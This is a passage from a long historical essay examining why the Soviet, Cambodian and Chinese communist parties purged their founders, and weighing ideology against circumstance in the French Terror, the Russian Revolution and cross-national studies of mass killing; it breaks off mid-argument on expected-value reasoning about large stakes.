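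Russell's companion Dora Black, whom he married the next year, travelled to Russia separately that same summer and came back enthusiastic. They quarrelled about it. Russell's evidence was no better than hers, but he had looked for signs of what power and certainty did to people, as few other visitors did.

Many of Russell's friends thought that a socialist should say nothing about Russia unless it was favourable, because criticism would help Winston Churchill and the others who wanted to crush the revolution by force. Russell hesitated, then published his critical book on Russia.

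## Why these movements killed their own founders

When Lenin died in January 1924, the Bolshevik Politburo had five full members besides Stalin. By the end of 1940 the Soviet state had executed three of them, an agent of Stalin had killed Trotsky in Mexico, and Mikhail Tomsky, a former head of the trade unions, had shot himself before the police could arrest him.

The Soviet and Cambodian parties each killed about seven in ten members of their Central Committees. The Chinese purge killed a smaller share of top leaders. Two of the ten generals made marshals in 1955 died in custody. Deng Xiaoping, the most important target after Liu Shaoqi, lost his posts but kept his party membership, and spent several years working in a provincial tractor factory. So we need to explain both why a ruling party turns on its founders and why it kills them instead of dismissing them.

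Historians and economists have offered four main explanations: the search for saboteurs, the difficulty of knowing who is loyal, fear of war, and rivalry. The explanations are compatible, but each fits some cases much better than others.

### A plan that could not be wrong

When Cambodian harvests missed the target of three tons per hectare, Pol Pot blamed saboteurs. Only officials could ruin a whole region's harvest, so he suspected the party's own regional leaders, some of whom had been in the movement as long as he had.

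A leader can also blame traitors without believing they exist. The Hoover Institution describes the Soviet show trials as partly a way to excuse the hardships and failings of industrialisation. One of its examples is the trial of the so-called Industrial Party, in which prosecutors accused the defendants of sabotage and espionage. The choice of victims cannot show whether a leader sincerely feared saboteurs or only wanted scapegoats, because either motive would lead to much the same victims.

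The search for saboteurs best explains the Cambodian purges of 1976 and 1977. It fits the Soviet case less well. Stalin's worst failure was the famine of 1932–33, yet he shot few senior communists over it. The worst shortages were over by 1937, which had the best harvest of the decade, but he killed most of the Central Committee that year and the next.

The timing is even stranger in China, because Mao attacked Liu after the economy had recovered. Mao's theory of a new ruling class also blamed officials for what had gone wrong, but harvest figures could not have proved or disproved it.

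### Loyalty that nobody could verify

Every member of a ruling communist party had good reason to sound loyal, so the leader could learn little from what they said. Stalin sometimes looked for stronger evidence by arresting his colleagues' relatives, including the wives of Molotov, of his own secretary and of Mikhail Kalinin, the nominal head of state. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2006), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, call loyal service after such an arrest the ultimate test. Molotov at first refused to vote for his wife's arrest but then gave in. Kaganovich said that his brother's arrest was none of his business. But a man may pass this test only because he is more frightened than before, and the arrest gives him a new reason to hate the leader.

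Gregory and his two co-authors, all economists, built a model of a ruler who cannot tell friends from enemies. He wants only to stay in power, and he will face a successful revolt if the share of enemies in the population rises above some tolerable level. His police try to identify enemies, but they make mistakes in both directions. He then works out how many of the people they accuse he must remove:

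share to remove = (share of enemies − tolerable share) ÷ (share of the accused who are enemies − tolerable share)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are enemies, and the ruler can tolerate enemies making up 5 percent of the population. The police judge each person correctly 80 percent of the time. They accuse 80 of the 100 enemies, but also 180 of the 900 loyal people, because loyal people are far more numerous. Only 80 of the 260 accused, or 31 percent, are enemies. To reach 5 percent, the ruler has to remove 194 of the accused, of whom about 60 are enemies and 134 are loyal. That leaves about 40 enemies among 806 people.

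The same calculation with better and worse police gives these results:

| Police judge correctly | People removed | Enemies removed | Loyal people removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 194 | 60 | 134 |
| 70% of the time | 321 | 66 | 255 |

A more nervous ruler also kills more people. If he will tolerate enemies making up only 3 percent of those who remain, and the police are right 80 percent of the time, he removes 252 people, about 175 of them loyal. If he will tolerate only 2 percent, even removing everyone the police accuse is not enough. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, stresses the least obvious result, that a rational ruler will knowingly kill innocent people, and will kill more of them when enemies are harder to identify.

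The economists apply this to Stalin's campaigns against ordinary citizens and explicitly exclude his purge of political rivals, which they consider a common kind of palace intrigue. But Stalin reasoned about the party in a similar way. In a remark they quote from the historian Jörg Baberowski, he said that "every communist is a possible hidden enemy" and that the purge would achieve its goal even if only 5 percent of those killed were real enemies (nineteen innocent deaths for each enemy). Yezhov told his officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away.

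The model describes the attitude well, but it is weak evidence about the cause. Gregory and colleagues think Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which in their model should have meant fewer killings. They answer that by 1937 he saw more enemies and had worse information about who they were. Part of their evidence that he saw more enemies is the size of the quotas for executions and imprisonment, which the model is supposed to explain. They say they have not proved that Stalin reasoned this way, only that his three campaigns are consistent with it.

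By their figures, the police executed or imprisoned about a third of the people they arrested in 1930 and 85 percent in 1937. If enemies were a minority, police who arrested people at random and judged them correctly more often than not would convict fewer than half of them. The 1930 rate fits this pattern. In 1937, the police were either arresting people already on their lists or had almost stopped trying to separate the innocent from the guilty.

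Mao's treatment of his colleagues fits the model poorly. He did not need to guess what Liu or Peng Dehuai thought about the famine, because both had told him.

### Fear of a fifth column

Stalin closely followed the Spanish Civil War, which gave rise to the phrase "fifth column" for hidden supporters who will help an invader. On 2 June 1937, explaining the arrest of several of his best generals, he told military leaders that the conspirators had wanted to make "a second Spain" of the Soviet Union. Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov, biographers of Yezhov, argue in their chapter *The Great Terror* that Stalin expected war from 1937 and wanted to purge the party and society at the same time, so that traitors at the top would find no support below.

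This view made Old Bolsheviks obvious suspects. Many had lived abroad and knew foreign socialists. Khlevniuk's *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) describes them as one of the regime's "risk groups", along with former members of the party's opposition factions and anyone who had voiced doubts about Stalin's course.

The defendants in the Moscow trials faced charges of spying for Germany, Japan and Poland (Kuromiya and Pepłoński 2009, *The Great Terror*). Nationwide, the police arrested 101,965 people as Polish spies, 52,906 as Japanese spies and 39,300 as German spies in 1937 and 1938. These countries did spy on the Soviet Union, and Poland had secretly encouraged separatists there, but the great majority of the charges were baseless. Stalin said in May 1937 that in intelligence "we cannot have friends", only clear enemies and potential ones. Kuromiya, in *Stalin’s Great Terror and Espionage*,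 sees the Terror as preparation for a showdown with Germany and Japan.

The American historian J. Arch Getty doubts that fear of war drove the Terror of 1937. He argues that nothing threatening happened abroad in the months around July 1937, and that Order 00447 did not mention a foreign danger. Khlevniuk replies that Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, civil war began in Spain that July, Germany and Japan signed a pact against international communism in November, and Japan attacked China on 7 July 1937. He adds that the orders against Poles, Germans and other nationalities clearly show a fear of foreign agents. He also points out that Getty quotes only half of a sentence from Bukharin's last letter and omits the half about war.

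Khlevniuk's argument is more convincing because the threat of war explains why the killing peaked in 1937, which neither failed harvests nor hidden disloyalty can do. Harrison, in *The Dictator and Defense*, adds that a frightened ruler might turn to the police because he can increase arrests at once, while an army, though a better defence against a foreign enemy, takes years to build.

Fear of war is a poor explanation for the purge of the Soviet army, in which the police killed three of the five marshals. Whitewood compares this purge with the mass operations and finds that both targeted groups the leaders thought dangerous to internal security. Stalin must have feared disloyal generals more than incompetent ones. He also ended the mass operations in November 1938, when Germany had already taken Austria and part of Czechoslovakia and war was more likely than in 1937.

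The Khmer Rouge were fighting a real war, which explains why they turned on the Eastern Zone in 1978 but not why they arrested senior communists in 1976, before the heavy fighting began. In China, a war scare came too late to explain the purge, though it probably hastened the death of one founder, Liu Shaoqi. In October 1969, fearing a Soviet attack, the leadership sent many veterans out of Beijing. Guards moved Liu, who was already gravely ill, to Kaifeng, where he died within a month.

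### Rivals with their own standing

Rulers with no plan to remake society have also killed their former comrades. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in July 1979, and within weeks had about twenty senior members of his own party shot. (Sonin does mention him among the dictators who claimed to be Stalin's disciples.) A founder has a reputation and followers that the ruler did not give him, so he could plausibly take the ruler's place.

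In 1927 Stalin still had colleagues who plainly thought of themselves as his equals. The transcript of a Politburo meeting that September, published by Gregory, records them and Stalin shouting at each other. Trotsky, Zinoviev and Kamenev demanded that the party publish their programme beside his, and reminded him that Lenin had recommended his removal. Trotsky also asked the chairman to let Stalin speak for longer. By November 1932 the Politburo was investigating Alexander Smirnov, an Old Bolshevik and Central Committee member, because informers said he had criticised Stalin in private, at drinking parties and similar gatherings.

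Rivalry explains the defeat of Stalin's opponents, but they were already beaten when he had them shot. Gregory and colleagues found no record that his associates had seriously tried to organise a coup. He also killed people who had helped him win, including Jan Rudzutak, the ally who chaired the 1927 meeting, who was shot in 1938.

Getty argues that the party's regional secretaries were still powerful and pushed Stalin into the mass operations because they feared losing elections under the new constitution. If so, Stalin had serious rivals in 1937. Khlevniuk's figures make this hard to believe. Of 58 leading regional and republican secretaries, 24 had already lost their posts by July 1937, when Stalin ordered the operations. Eleven more lost theirs that month, and almost all the rest did by the end of the year. Anton Vainov, the secretary in Yaroslavl, had a network of loyal subordinates,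 but Stalin criticised him fairly mildly in March and he was out of his job by May. He was under arrest in June, and the police shot him soon afterwards.

Rivalry fits the Chinese case best. Liu had his own standing in the party and had managed the recovery from the famine, and Lin Biao commanded the army when he and Mao fell out. Deng's survival also fits, since Mao could bring him back when he needed an administrator and then dismiss him again.

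In Cambodia, rivalry partly explains who was killed. Sao Phim and Ruos Nhim, who were both purged, ran regions and had their own troops. But Ta Mok, who also had a region and an army, survived and supplied many of the men who purged the others. Hu Nim, the information minister, commanded no troops, but the prison staff killed him too.

### Cuba and Vietnam

Certainty, secret police and foreign threats were not enough to make a movement kill its founders. The communist leaders of Cuba and Vietnam had all three and did not kill each other. None of the eight members of Cuba's first communist Politburo, formed in 1965, was imprisoned or executed.

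The Cuban government had real traitors and invaders to fear. The CIA repeatedly plotted to kill Fidel Castro and in April 1961 landed an army of exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The police detained tens of thousands of suspects and released most of them after the invasion failed. Castro did not spare every founder. Huber Matos, a rebel commander, protested against communist influence in 1959 and served twenty years in prison. In 1961, firing squads executed two other former commanders who had turned against the government. In 1989, the government shot Arnaldo Ochoa, a decorated general, for drug smuggling.

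Castro also had to explain a failed plan. He had promised a sugar harvest of ten million tons in 1970. Cuba neglected much of the rest of its economy for the harvest but produced only about eight and a half million. He announced the failure himself, took a share of the blame and said the people could replace the leaders if they wished.

Most of the founding leaders of Vietnam's communist party died of old age, but the party did kill and imprison some of its own members. During the land reform of 1953 to 1956, it executed thousands of people, including loyal party members whom local activists had labelled as landlords. The party admitted serious errors in the autumn of 1956. Its general secretary, Truong Chinh, resigned but stayed in the Politburo, and he became general secretary again thirty years later. During the war with the United States, when enemy agents were crossing the border, the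 police arrested dozens of party members accused of following the Soviet line and held some of them for years without trial.

Neither party was gentle, and Vietnam's had murdered rival Marxists in 1945. But both differed from Stalin's party in that their leaders could lose an argument or admit a failure without inventing a conspiracy. In Vietnam, several men of similar standing shared power, so none could easily have destroyed the rest. In Cuba, Castro's authority was so secure that he may not have needed to destroy his colleagues. Two cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters more, and Stalin's security in 1937 did not restrain him.

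### Why devotion gave no protection

The founders who were killed had usually shared the leader's goal since youth and had suffered for it. A suspicious leader could count nearly all of this history against them, though it was strong evidence of their good faith. They had learned to keep secrets and deceive the police during years underground, and they had made foreign friends in exile. Their high office would have let them sabotage the plan, and their long service had won them followers.

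The founders were loyal to the cause as well as to the leader, so they could decide that he was betraying it. Trotsky and Peng Dehuai criticised their leaders in the name of communism. A careerist who cared only about his job had no such basis for criticism, so a leader who identified the cause with himself had some reason to consider him safer. In 1794, the French revolutionaries guillotined Georges Danton, a founder of their republic, on a similar charge of betraying the cause.

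Stalin's closest surviving colleagues, such as Molotov and Kaganovich, were believers too, but they owed their positions to him. Pol Pot mostly spared the men he had known in Paris, including his brother-in-law, Ieng Sary. These ties protected people better than service to the revolution did, though not reliably. Son Sen, who had belonged to the Paris circle and supervised the S-21 prison, survived the purges of the 1970s, but Pol Pot had him murdered in 1997.

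## Ideology or circumstance: what explains the killing

The French revolutionaries who guillotined Danton in April 1794 had been executing their opponents for about a year. Historians have argued ever since about what caused this Terror. Some blame the war and the revolts the government faced, and others blame the ideas the revolutionaries brought to power. Historians of Russia later had the same argument, often with France in mind, and political scientists have tried to settle it by comparing many countries.

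### The French Terror of 1793–94

In the spring of 1793 the French Republic was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain and the Dutch Republic. In March peasants in the Vendée, in the west, rose against conscription and in defence of their priests. In April the Republic's leading general, Charles Dumouriez, defected to the Austrians. That summer Lyon and other cities rejected the authority of Paris, and in August royalists in Toulon handed the port to the British. Alphonse Aulard and Albert Mathiez, leading French historians of the early twentieth century, saw the Terror as an emergency government that the revolutionaries improvised to survive these threats. In 1920 Mathiez, who admired both the revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks, compared the two.

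The best evidence for this view is geographical. In *The Incidence of the Terror* (1935), the historian Donald Greer counted about 17,000 death sentences. Courts in the west and south-east, where the main revolts were, passed 71 percent of them, and Paris passed 16 percent. Many quiet regions executed hardly anyone. The whole country had the same laws and official ideas, so ideas alone cannot explain the difference.

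François Furet, who had been a communist in his youth, argued against the explanation from circumstance in *Penser la Révolution française* (1978). In his account, once the revolutionaries had denied the king's authority, they placed all power in the people, whom nobody could consult directly. Politicians therefore competed to speak in the people's name. If the people had a single will, opposition could come only from its enemies, so the revolutionaries needed to believe in an aristocratic plot whether or not one existed. Furet thought this way of thinking was already present in 1789, three years before the war.

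Furet could also point to the timing of the Terror. A law of 10 June 1794 took away defence lawyers and left death as the only penalty. The tribunal in Paris condemned about 1,250 people in the fourteen months before the law and almost 1,400 in the seven weeks after it. The French victory at Fleurus on 26 June removed the danger of invasion, but the executions went on for another month, until Maximilien Robespierre's colleagues overthrew him.

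The Paris figures exaggerate the trend, because the government had closed most provincial tribunals that spring and sent their suspects to the capital. Nationally, death sentences peaked in December 1793 and January 1794, at more than 3,000 a month. But this timing does not show that the Terror was self-defence either. Lyon had surrendered in October, and the army had destroyed the main Vendée force just before Christmas. In January General Louis-Marie Turreau sent columns of troops through the region to burn villages, and they killed thousands of inhabitants, including supporters of the Republic. Violence that rises after the danger has passed is strong evidence against self-defence, but it could come from revenge as easily as from doctrine.

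Furet's argument also risks reading the outcome back into the ideas. Shorten (2015), in *Rethinking Totalitarian Ideology*, criticises Bertrand Russell's remark that Hitler was an outcome of Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the philosopher from whom the revolutionaries took the idea of a general will. Shorten thinks it very unlikely that a modern ideology was already present in an old text. Later readers can derive an ideology from such a text, but a historian then has to show how they adapted the text's ideas.

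The American historian Timothy Tackett looked for that evidence in the letters and diaries people wrote during the Revolution, before they knew how it would end. In *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015), he describes revolutionaries who did not set out to use terror and came to it through fear. In an earlier study, he had found that deputies rarely mentioned grand conspiracies in the first two years but did so far more after June 1791, when the king tried to flee the country. Robespierre had asked the assembly to abolish the death penalty only weeks before the king's attempt.

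These dates count against Furet, because if the belief in plots came from the doctrine of 1789, it should have been strong that year. Some of the plots were also real, including those of the king and Dumouriez. But fear alone does not explain whom people suspected. Revolutionaries who thought the people had one will were more likely to treat a critic such as Danton as a traitor, so Furet's account complements Tackett's.

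### The Russian version

Richard Pipes, an American historian, argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that Lenin wanted terror from the beginning. Lenin had written in 1906 that the party must not hide from the masses the need for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination". This was eleven years before he took power, though only months after the Tsar's artillery had crushed a workers' rising in Moscow. Besides ideas, Pipes stressed Lenin's character and a long tradition of Russian rulers who treated the country as their property.

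Martin Malia gave doctrine a larger role in *The Soviet Tragedy* (1994). He understood socialism as the abolition of private property, profit and the market, and he thought no modern economy could work without them. A party determined to abolish them would therefore have to use force against people who kept trading, then lie about the results. He concluded that "there is no such thing as socialism, and the Soviet Union built it". His account fits collectivization well, because the party needed the police to replace a poor farming system with a worse one. It does less to explain why Stalin had Polish railway workers and his own generals shot.

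In his introduction to *The Black Book of Communism* (1997), the French historian Stéphane Courtois attributed the killing to ideology. Communist governments had killed on a large scale in Russia, China, Cambodia and elsewhere, he argued, and these countries had little in common apart from their rulers' beliefs. He put the death toll near 100 million. Two of the book's main contributors, Nicolas Werth and Jean-Louis Margolin, publicly rejected that total and his comparison of communism with Nazism. His argument from ideology is a good one, but it has to account for the many communist states that did not kill on this scale. The rulers of Russia, China and Cambodia also had more in common than their beliefs, since all had fought civil wars.

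Sheila Fitzpatrick considers the civil war the Bolshevik party's formative experience. Most of the people who joined in those years learned to govern by commanding, requisitioning and shooting, and they took these habits into peacetime. But she observes that the Bolsheviks had risked the war and may even have wanted it.

In *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), Alexander Rabinowitch uses records from the party's first year in power in Petrograd to argue that circumstance, more than ideology, explains the killing. He finds that a loosely organised and argumentative party became a dictatorship through a series of emergencies, including the German advance and severe hunger. His most striking example is Moisei Uritsky, who as head of the Petrograd Cheka resisted pressure from colleagues to shoot prisoners. Mass shootings began there after an assassin killed him. Uritsky's resistance suggests that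 Bolshevik ideology did not make terror inevitable.

Arno Mayer compares the French and Russian revolutions in *The Furies* (2000). He argues that there is no revolution without a counter-revolution, and that each side's violence provokes the other's revenge. People without a utopian plan also killed during the Russian Civil War, when anti-Bolshevik forces, including White armies, murdered tens of thousands of Jews.

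Finland offers a closer comparison. Its conservative Whites won a short civil war against socialist Reds in the spring of 1918. They executed at least 8,000 people, and about 12,000 more died in prison camps, mostly from hunger and disease. The executions alone killed about one Finn in 400, while Ryan's average for the Cheka implies about one person in 1,200 over more than four years. So a government with no plan to remake society can kill a larger share of its people than Lenin's did. But the Finnish government pardoned most of its prisoners within months, and by the spring of 1919 socialists were again the largest party in parliament. That spring the Bolsheviks were just beginning to arrest other socialists as hostages. Circumstances seem to explain the first burst of killing in both countries, but much less of what came afterwards.

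Peter Holquist's *Making War, Forging Revolution* (2002) gives weight to both ideology and circumstance. He studied the Don region in southern Russia from 1914 to 1921 and found that the Bolsheviks invented few of their methods. During the First World War the Tsar's government deported hundreds of thousands of Jews and Germans from border areas, read private letters to judge the public mood, and assigned grain quotas to the provinces. The liberals and socialists who replaced it in 1917 declared a state monopoly on grain. The White armies used similar methods. In Holquist's view, the Bolsheviks differed in using wartime methods to remake society and in keeping them after the war.

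Both ideology and circumstance shaped the terror on the Don. In January 1919 the party leadership ordered mass terror against wealthy Cossacks, the soldier-farmers who had supplied the Tsar's cavalry, whom it regarded as enemies on ideological grounds. A Cossack revolt behind the Red Army's lines forced the leadership to withdraw the order in March.

The strongest evidence for Holquist's position is from 1930, when the government brought back grain quotas, deportation and hostile categories of peasant. The civil war had ended nine years earlier and no army was invading. The war scare of 1927 and the grain shortage that followed it lend some support to the argument from circumstance, but they do not explain why the party decided to eliminate a class. Doctrine alone does not explain the decision either, because the same party had tolerated private farming for most of the 1920s, and Bukharin,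 who was as much a Marxist as Stalin, wanted to keep allowing it.

### Comparing many countries

Historians cannot rerun the Russian civil war with a different party in charge, so political scientists compare crises that led to mass killing with crises that did not.

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, used a case-control design to compare crises that led to genocide or "politicide", the mass murder of political opponents, with crises that did not. She began with 126 internal wars and regime collapses that started between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, the government or its rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide. All 126 were serious crises, so crisis alone cannot explain why only some led to mass killing.

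Six things raised the risk:

- more severe upheaval
- an earlier genocide
- autocratic government
- a ruling elite drawn from an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade
- an exclusionary ideology, meaning that the leaders had some overriding purpose which, in their view, justified persecuting or eliminating a category of people

By one estimate, among countries already in crisis, an exclusionary ideology made the odds of mass killing about two and a half times as high, and autocracy raised them somewhat more. So ideology mattered, but as one of several causes.

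The design is good, but 35 cases are few for separating six causes. There is also a risk of circularity, since a researcher who knows that a government committed genocide may judge its ideology more exclusionary than she otherwise would. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) tested the model on more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecasts without adjustment. It identified two of the six factors, earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the elite, as having been overrated, but not ideology. A model can identify real causes and still forecast badly, because genocide is rare.

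Kim (2018), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, used yearly data from 1955 to 2004 and found that leaders who had come to power through revolution were more likely than other leaders to start a genocide or politicide. He argues that this is because revolutionaries are more committed to transforming society, more willing to take risks and more inclined to think violence works, and because they tend to command disciplined, loyal organisations that can carry out mass killing. Only the commitment to transforming society is clearly about ideology. A revolutionary with no interest in doctrine would still have learned to take risks and built an army, so Kim's result supports Fitzpatrick almost as well as it supports Malia.

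Other researchers start from the threats a government faces. Hong and Kim (2019), in *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?*, describe mass killing as usually a policy response to threats, with war and revolution among the main causes. Valentino's strategic account belongs partly to this group. He argues that leaders turn to mass killing when other methods seem to have failed or look too costly, but that their goals come from ideology. Leaders who want to take land from a hundred million peasants, for example, are acting on a belief, even if they turn to killing only when the peasants resist.

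The most common strategic explanation is that governments kill civilians to deprive guerrillas of food and shelter. Van der Maat, in *Genocidal Consolidation*, points out that in about 40 percent of episodes of mass violence, including Cambodia's, the victims lived in areas the government already controlled. Researchers have tended to attribute these cases to leaders' ideology or treat them as unique. He proposes that the leaders were using the violence to deal with rivals inside their own regime. This fits the purge of Cambodia's Eastern Zone, whose secretary had his own troops, but not the hunger of the regime's first two years, when the leaders were trying to export rice.

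Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, makes a longer historical comparison, using data from 1800 to 2020. He assumes that perpetrators want territory and that a sense of "us" and "them" makes them readier to kill for it. He found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations do not show whether identity caused the conflicts or leaders used it to recruit for conflicts they already wanted.

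### Leader Maynard on people who half believe

Most of these studies look for ideology in leaders. Jonathan Leader Maynard, a British political theorist, argues in *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* that this misses much of ideology's effect. Researchers have found that most killers are ordinary people rather than fanatics, and some have concluded that ideology mattered little to them. Maynard thinks this does not follow, because a man may have doubts, feel no hatred and take part mainly for his career, yet still need to believe that his victims are dangerous before he can shoot them.

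He therefore defines ideology broadly, as a distinctive set of ideas, including beliefs about facts as well as values, that members of a group share and use to understand politics. He expects conviction to be strongest among the people who make the policy. For those who carry it out, ideology may only make killing seem permissible, and it may give bystanders a reason not to interfere. He also objects to separating "ideological" killings from those done for money or security. Belgium exploited the Congo for profit, but colonial ideas about Africans helped make the cruelty acceptable.

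Leader Maynard's thesis, *Ideologies and Mass Violence* (2014), describes six ways in which ideas justify violence. The examples in the table are from the Soviet and Cambodian cases and are not his.

| Mechanism | How it justifies violence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | Makes victims seem less than human | Pol Pot compared traitors to microbes |
| Guilt-attribution | Blames victims for crimes | Stalin accused hungry peasants of a "silent war" |
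| Threat-construction | Presents victims as dangerous | Yezhov's lists of former kulaks |
| Deagentification | Makes the violence seem like nobody's choice | Kopelev told himself he served "historical necessity" |
| Virtuetalk | Treats harshness as a virtue | Lenin asked for "tougher people" |
| Future-bias | Sets great future benefits against present deaths | Trotsky's argument from ends to means |

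Kopelev illustrates this best, because he needed several of these ideas at once to keep going. The scheme also narrows the historians' dispute, because a threat is a circumstance, but people act on the threat they think they face. The leaders of Finland and Russia both faced armed enemies in 1918, but only the Russians had a theory that the danger would last until a whole class had disappeared.

A drawback of so broad a definition is that ideology is almost always present. Leader Maynard applies the six mechanisms to the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities as well as to Nazi and Stalinist violence. If the mechanisms are found everywhere, their presence cannot explain why some governments killed millions and others did not. He answers that researchers can define narrower types of ideology when they need them. Harff's exclusionary ideology is one such attempt, though he thinks she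 leaves the term unclear.

### The fanaticism dataset

David Althaus and his co-authors use a much narrower idea, ideological fanaticism, which combines dogmatic certainty, a division of people into good and evil, and readiness to use any violence. They listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst killed 181 million, or 68 percent of the total. They judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including Stalin's and Mao's killings and the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China. The other two are the First World War and King Leopold II of Belgium's rule in the Congo.

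They also classified the episodes that each killed more than 500,000 people, which together account for 253 million deaths. By their count, fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of these deaths and non-fanatical ones for 16 percent, with the rest in neither class. Totalitarian governments were responsible for 60 percent, and democracies for less than 3 percent. They think fanatics create totalitarian states more often than the reverse, because Lenin, Hitler and Mao held their views years before they ruled.

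The results depend on several choices, most of which the compilers acknowledge:

- They count only intentional deaths. This leaves out the Great Leap Forward, with about 30 million dead, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million.
- They include the Ukrainian famine because they believe Stalin deliberately made it worse, which historians dispute.
- They split the Second World War into three entries. Counting it once would still leave most of the deaths with fanatical movements.
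- For the Taiping Rebellion they include deaths from hunger and disease, and estimate that only about half of the victims died by direct violence.
- They do not adjust for population. If they did, the Napoleonic Wars would probably enter the top ten, and the eight fanatical cases would become seven.

Leaving out famines makes a fairly small difference. Adding the Great Leap to the fanatical total and the Indian famines to the non-fanatical one would lower the fanatical share of deaths from 69 to about 66 percent and raise the non-fanatical share from 16 to about 22 percent. The stated reason for excluding famines is that intended deaths reveal what people ultimately want. But this leaves out the Great Leap, the deadliest act of any sincere utopian, which the same analysis attributes to a delusion about farming.

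The larger weakness is the judgement that fanaticism was a "major driver". The compilers say they are not historians, and they offer their sense that it was among the handful of most important causes in each case, which they did not test. The list also contains only atrocities, so it cannot show how often fanatics in power refrained from them. Harff and Kim included cases where no mass killing happened, which makes their smaller samples better evidence about causes.

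### Conquest, Indonesia and the imbalance of power

Critics of the dataset point out that people do not need an ideology to kill on a huge scale. The Mongols killed millions in the thirteenth century because they wanted an empire, and they tolerated the religions of the people they conquered. The dataset starts in 1800, so it leaves out the Mongols, the conquest of the Americas and most of the Atlantic slave trade. Althaus replied that Genghis Khan seems to have believed Heaven had destined him to rule the world. He may have, but nearly every conqueror has believed something similar, and if that counts as fanaticism, the finding becomes much less interesting.

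One critic compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant and said the rider is not the reason it tramples people. He made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge, which he called useless and self-destructive. The exception is reasonable. A ruler gains land by conquest but very little by shooting his best generals before a war, so the purge is harder to explain without some false belief.

The same critic thought the real cause was an imbalance of power, with the Mongols and the European colonists killing because their victims could not stop them. Althaus answered that wars are more likely between equals, and that the years of greatest American dominance, from about 1990 to 2015, were unusually peaceful. This is a good reply about wars between states, but not about what governments do to their own citizens. The kulaks, the peasants of Henan and the evacuees of Phnom Penh were all nearly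 defenceless. Armed Cossacks had forced the Bolsheviks to withdraw an order, which unarmed peasants could not do. Unchecked power looks close to necessary for these killings, but it was not sufficient, since most governments can overpower any village and do not starve it.

The Indonesian killings of 1965–66 are a harder case for the dataset. After rebel soldiers murdered six generals, the army and allied civilian groups killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly communists and people accused of being communists. The United States encouraged them and supplied intelligence. An Indonesian doctoral student in sociology cited the killings to argue that people who see their own ideas as rational and universal can also support mass killing. Althaus agreed that the killings were among the worst atrocities of the century, but blamed a fanatical anti-communism and said liberal governments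 had betrayed their own principles by supporting them.

Other readers noticed that communists use the same defence when they say that Stalin betrayed Marx. Althaus replied that the cases differ because the CIA had to hide operations that broke the rules of its own system, whereas single-party rule and the suppression of class enemies were part of Lenin's design. He is right about Lenin's design, but nobody in the Indonesian army was trying to build a perfect society, and if fear of communists counts as fanaticism, then so might any fear strong enough to make people kill. The Indonesian case fits Mayer's account of revolution and counter-revolution at least as well, with counter-revolutionaries doing nearly all of the killing.

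## Mistaken beliefs, moral views or cruelty

An ideology can lead a well-meaning ruler to kill by giving him false beliefs about the world, for example that crowded seedlings produce bigger harvests, or about people, for example that hungry peasants are saboteurs. It can also persuade him that a great future good outweighs the lives of people living now. But his character may matter more than his doctrine if he is cruel or has an inflated sense of his own importance.

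Mistaken beliefs, bad moral views or cruelty can each start a famine, so the deaths alone don't show which one a ruler had. His response when he learns the truth is better evidence.

| The ruler's only fault | What he would do on learning the truth |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about the world | Stop the plan, feed people and thank whoever told him |
| False beliefs about people | Release the accused and help them |
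| A moral view that future good outweighs present lives | Continue with regret, keep deaths to a minimum, and stop if the plan could not work |
| Cruelty or grandiosity | Ignore the deaths or hide them, and punish whoever told him |

### What the leaders did when they learned the truth

Mao sometimes acted as if he had simply been wrong about farming, as when he called off the killing of sparrows. But a mistake about farming cannot explain why he revived the Great Leap Forward after the 1959 Lushan conference with an even harsher campaign against "rightists". The political scientist Thomas Bernstein found, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), that Mao had already recognised such campaigns as a major cause of the deaths, because they frightened officials into putting production first. In late 1958 he had also strongly condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without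 enough food or rest.

Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance during the worst months of the famine. A ruler whose only fault is ignorance has every reason to want bad news, but in the autumn of 1959 Mao punished people for the honest reports he had asked for that spring. Bernstein (2013), reviewing Zhou Xun's document collection *The Great Famine in China, 1958–1962*, counts six cases in which investigators found that local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao and other leaders. In one, a Guizhou propaganda official who had written to Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation was publicly humiliated and sentenced to hard labour.

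False beliefs about people are harder to correct than false beliefs about crops. An empty barn, for example, may mean that a peasant has no grain or that he has hidden it well. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* argues that Stalin turned a bad harvest into a catastrophe by insisting that peasants were hiding grain and by continuing to collect it.

But even a peasant who really was hiding grain would have had children who needed to eat. To let a family starve, a ruler must also think that they deserve it or that their lives matter little. Stalin expressed this view of "idlers", and Ellman shows that officials repeated it. Ukraine's agriculture commissar toured starving districts in March 1933 and reported that hard-working farmers wanted the idlers and thieves to die of hunger.

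That winter the police were also planning to deport two million more peasants. They put the cost at 1.4 billion roubles, which Molotov considered a gross exaggeration, and by July the target had fallen to 550,000. Ellman thinks the expense was an important reason for the cut. A ruler who had merely misjudged the peasants would have reconsidered the deportations for moral reasons rather than to save money.

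### The arithmetic of large stakes

Someone who believes that a future good can outweigh present lives can justify killing without making any mistake about crops or saboteurs. Suppose a plan will cost 5 million lives and, if it works, will bring a benefit worth 100 million lives, perhaps by ending poverty for a whole population. If the ruler simply compares expected gains with losses, he should go ahead whenever:

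chance of success × 100 million > 5 million

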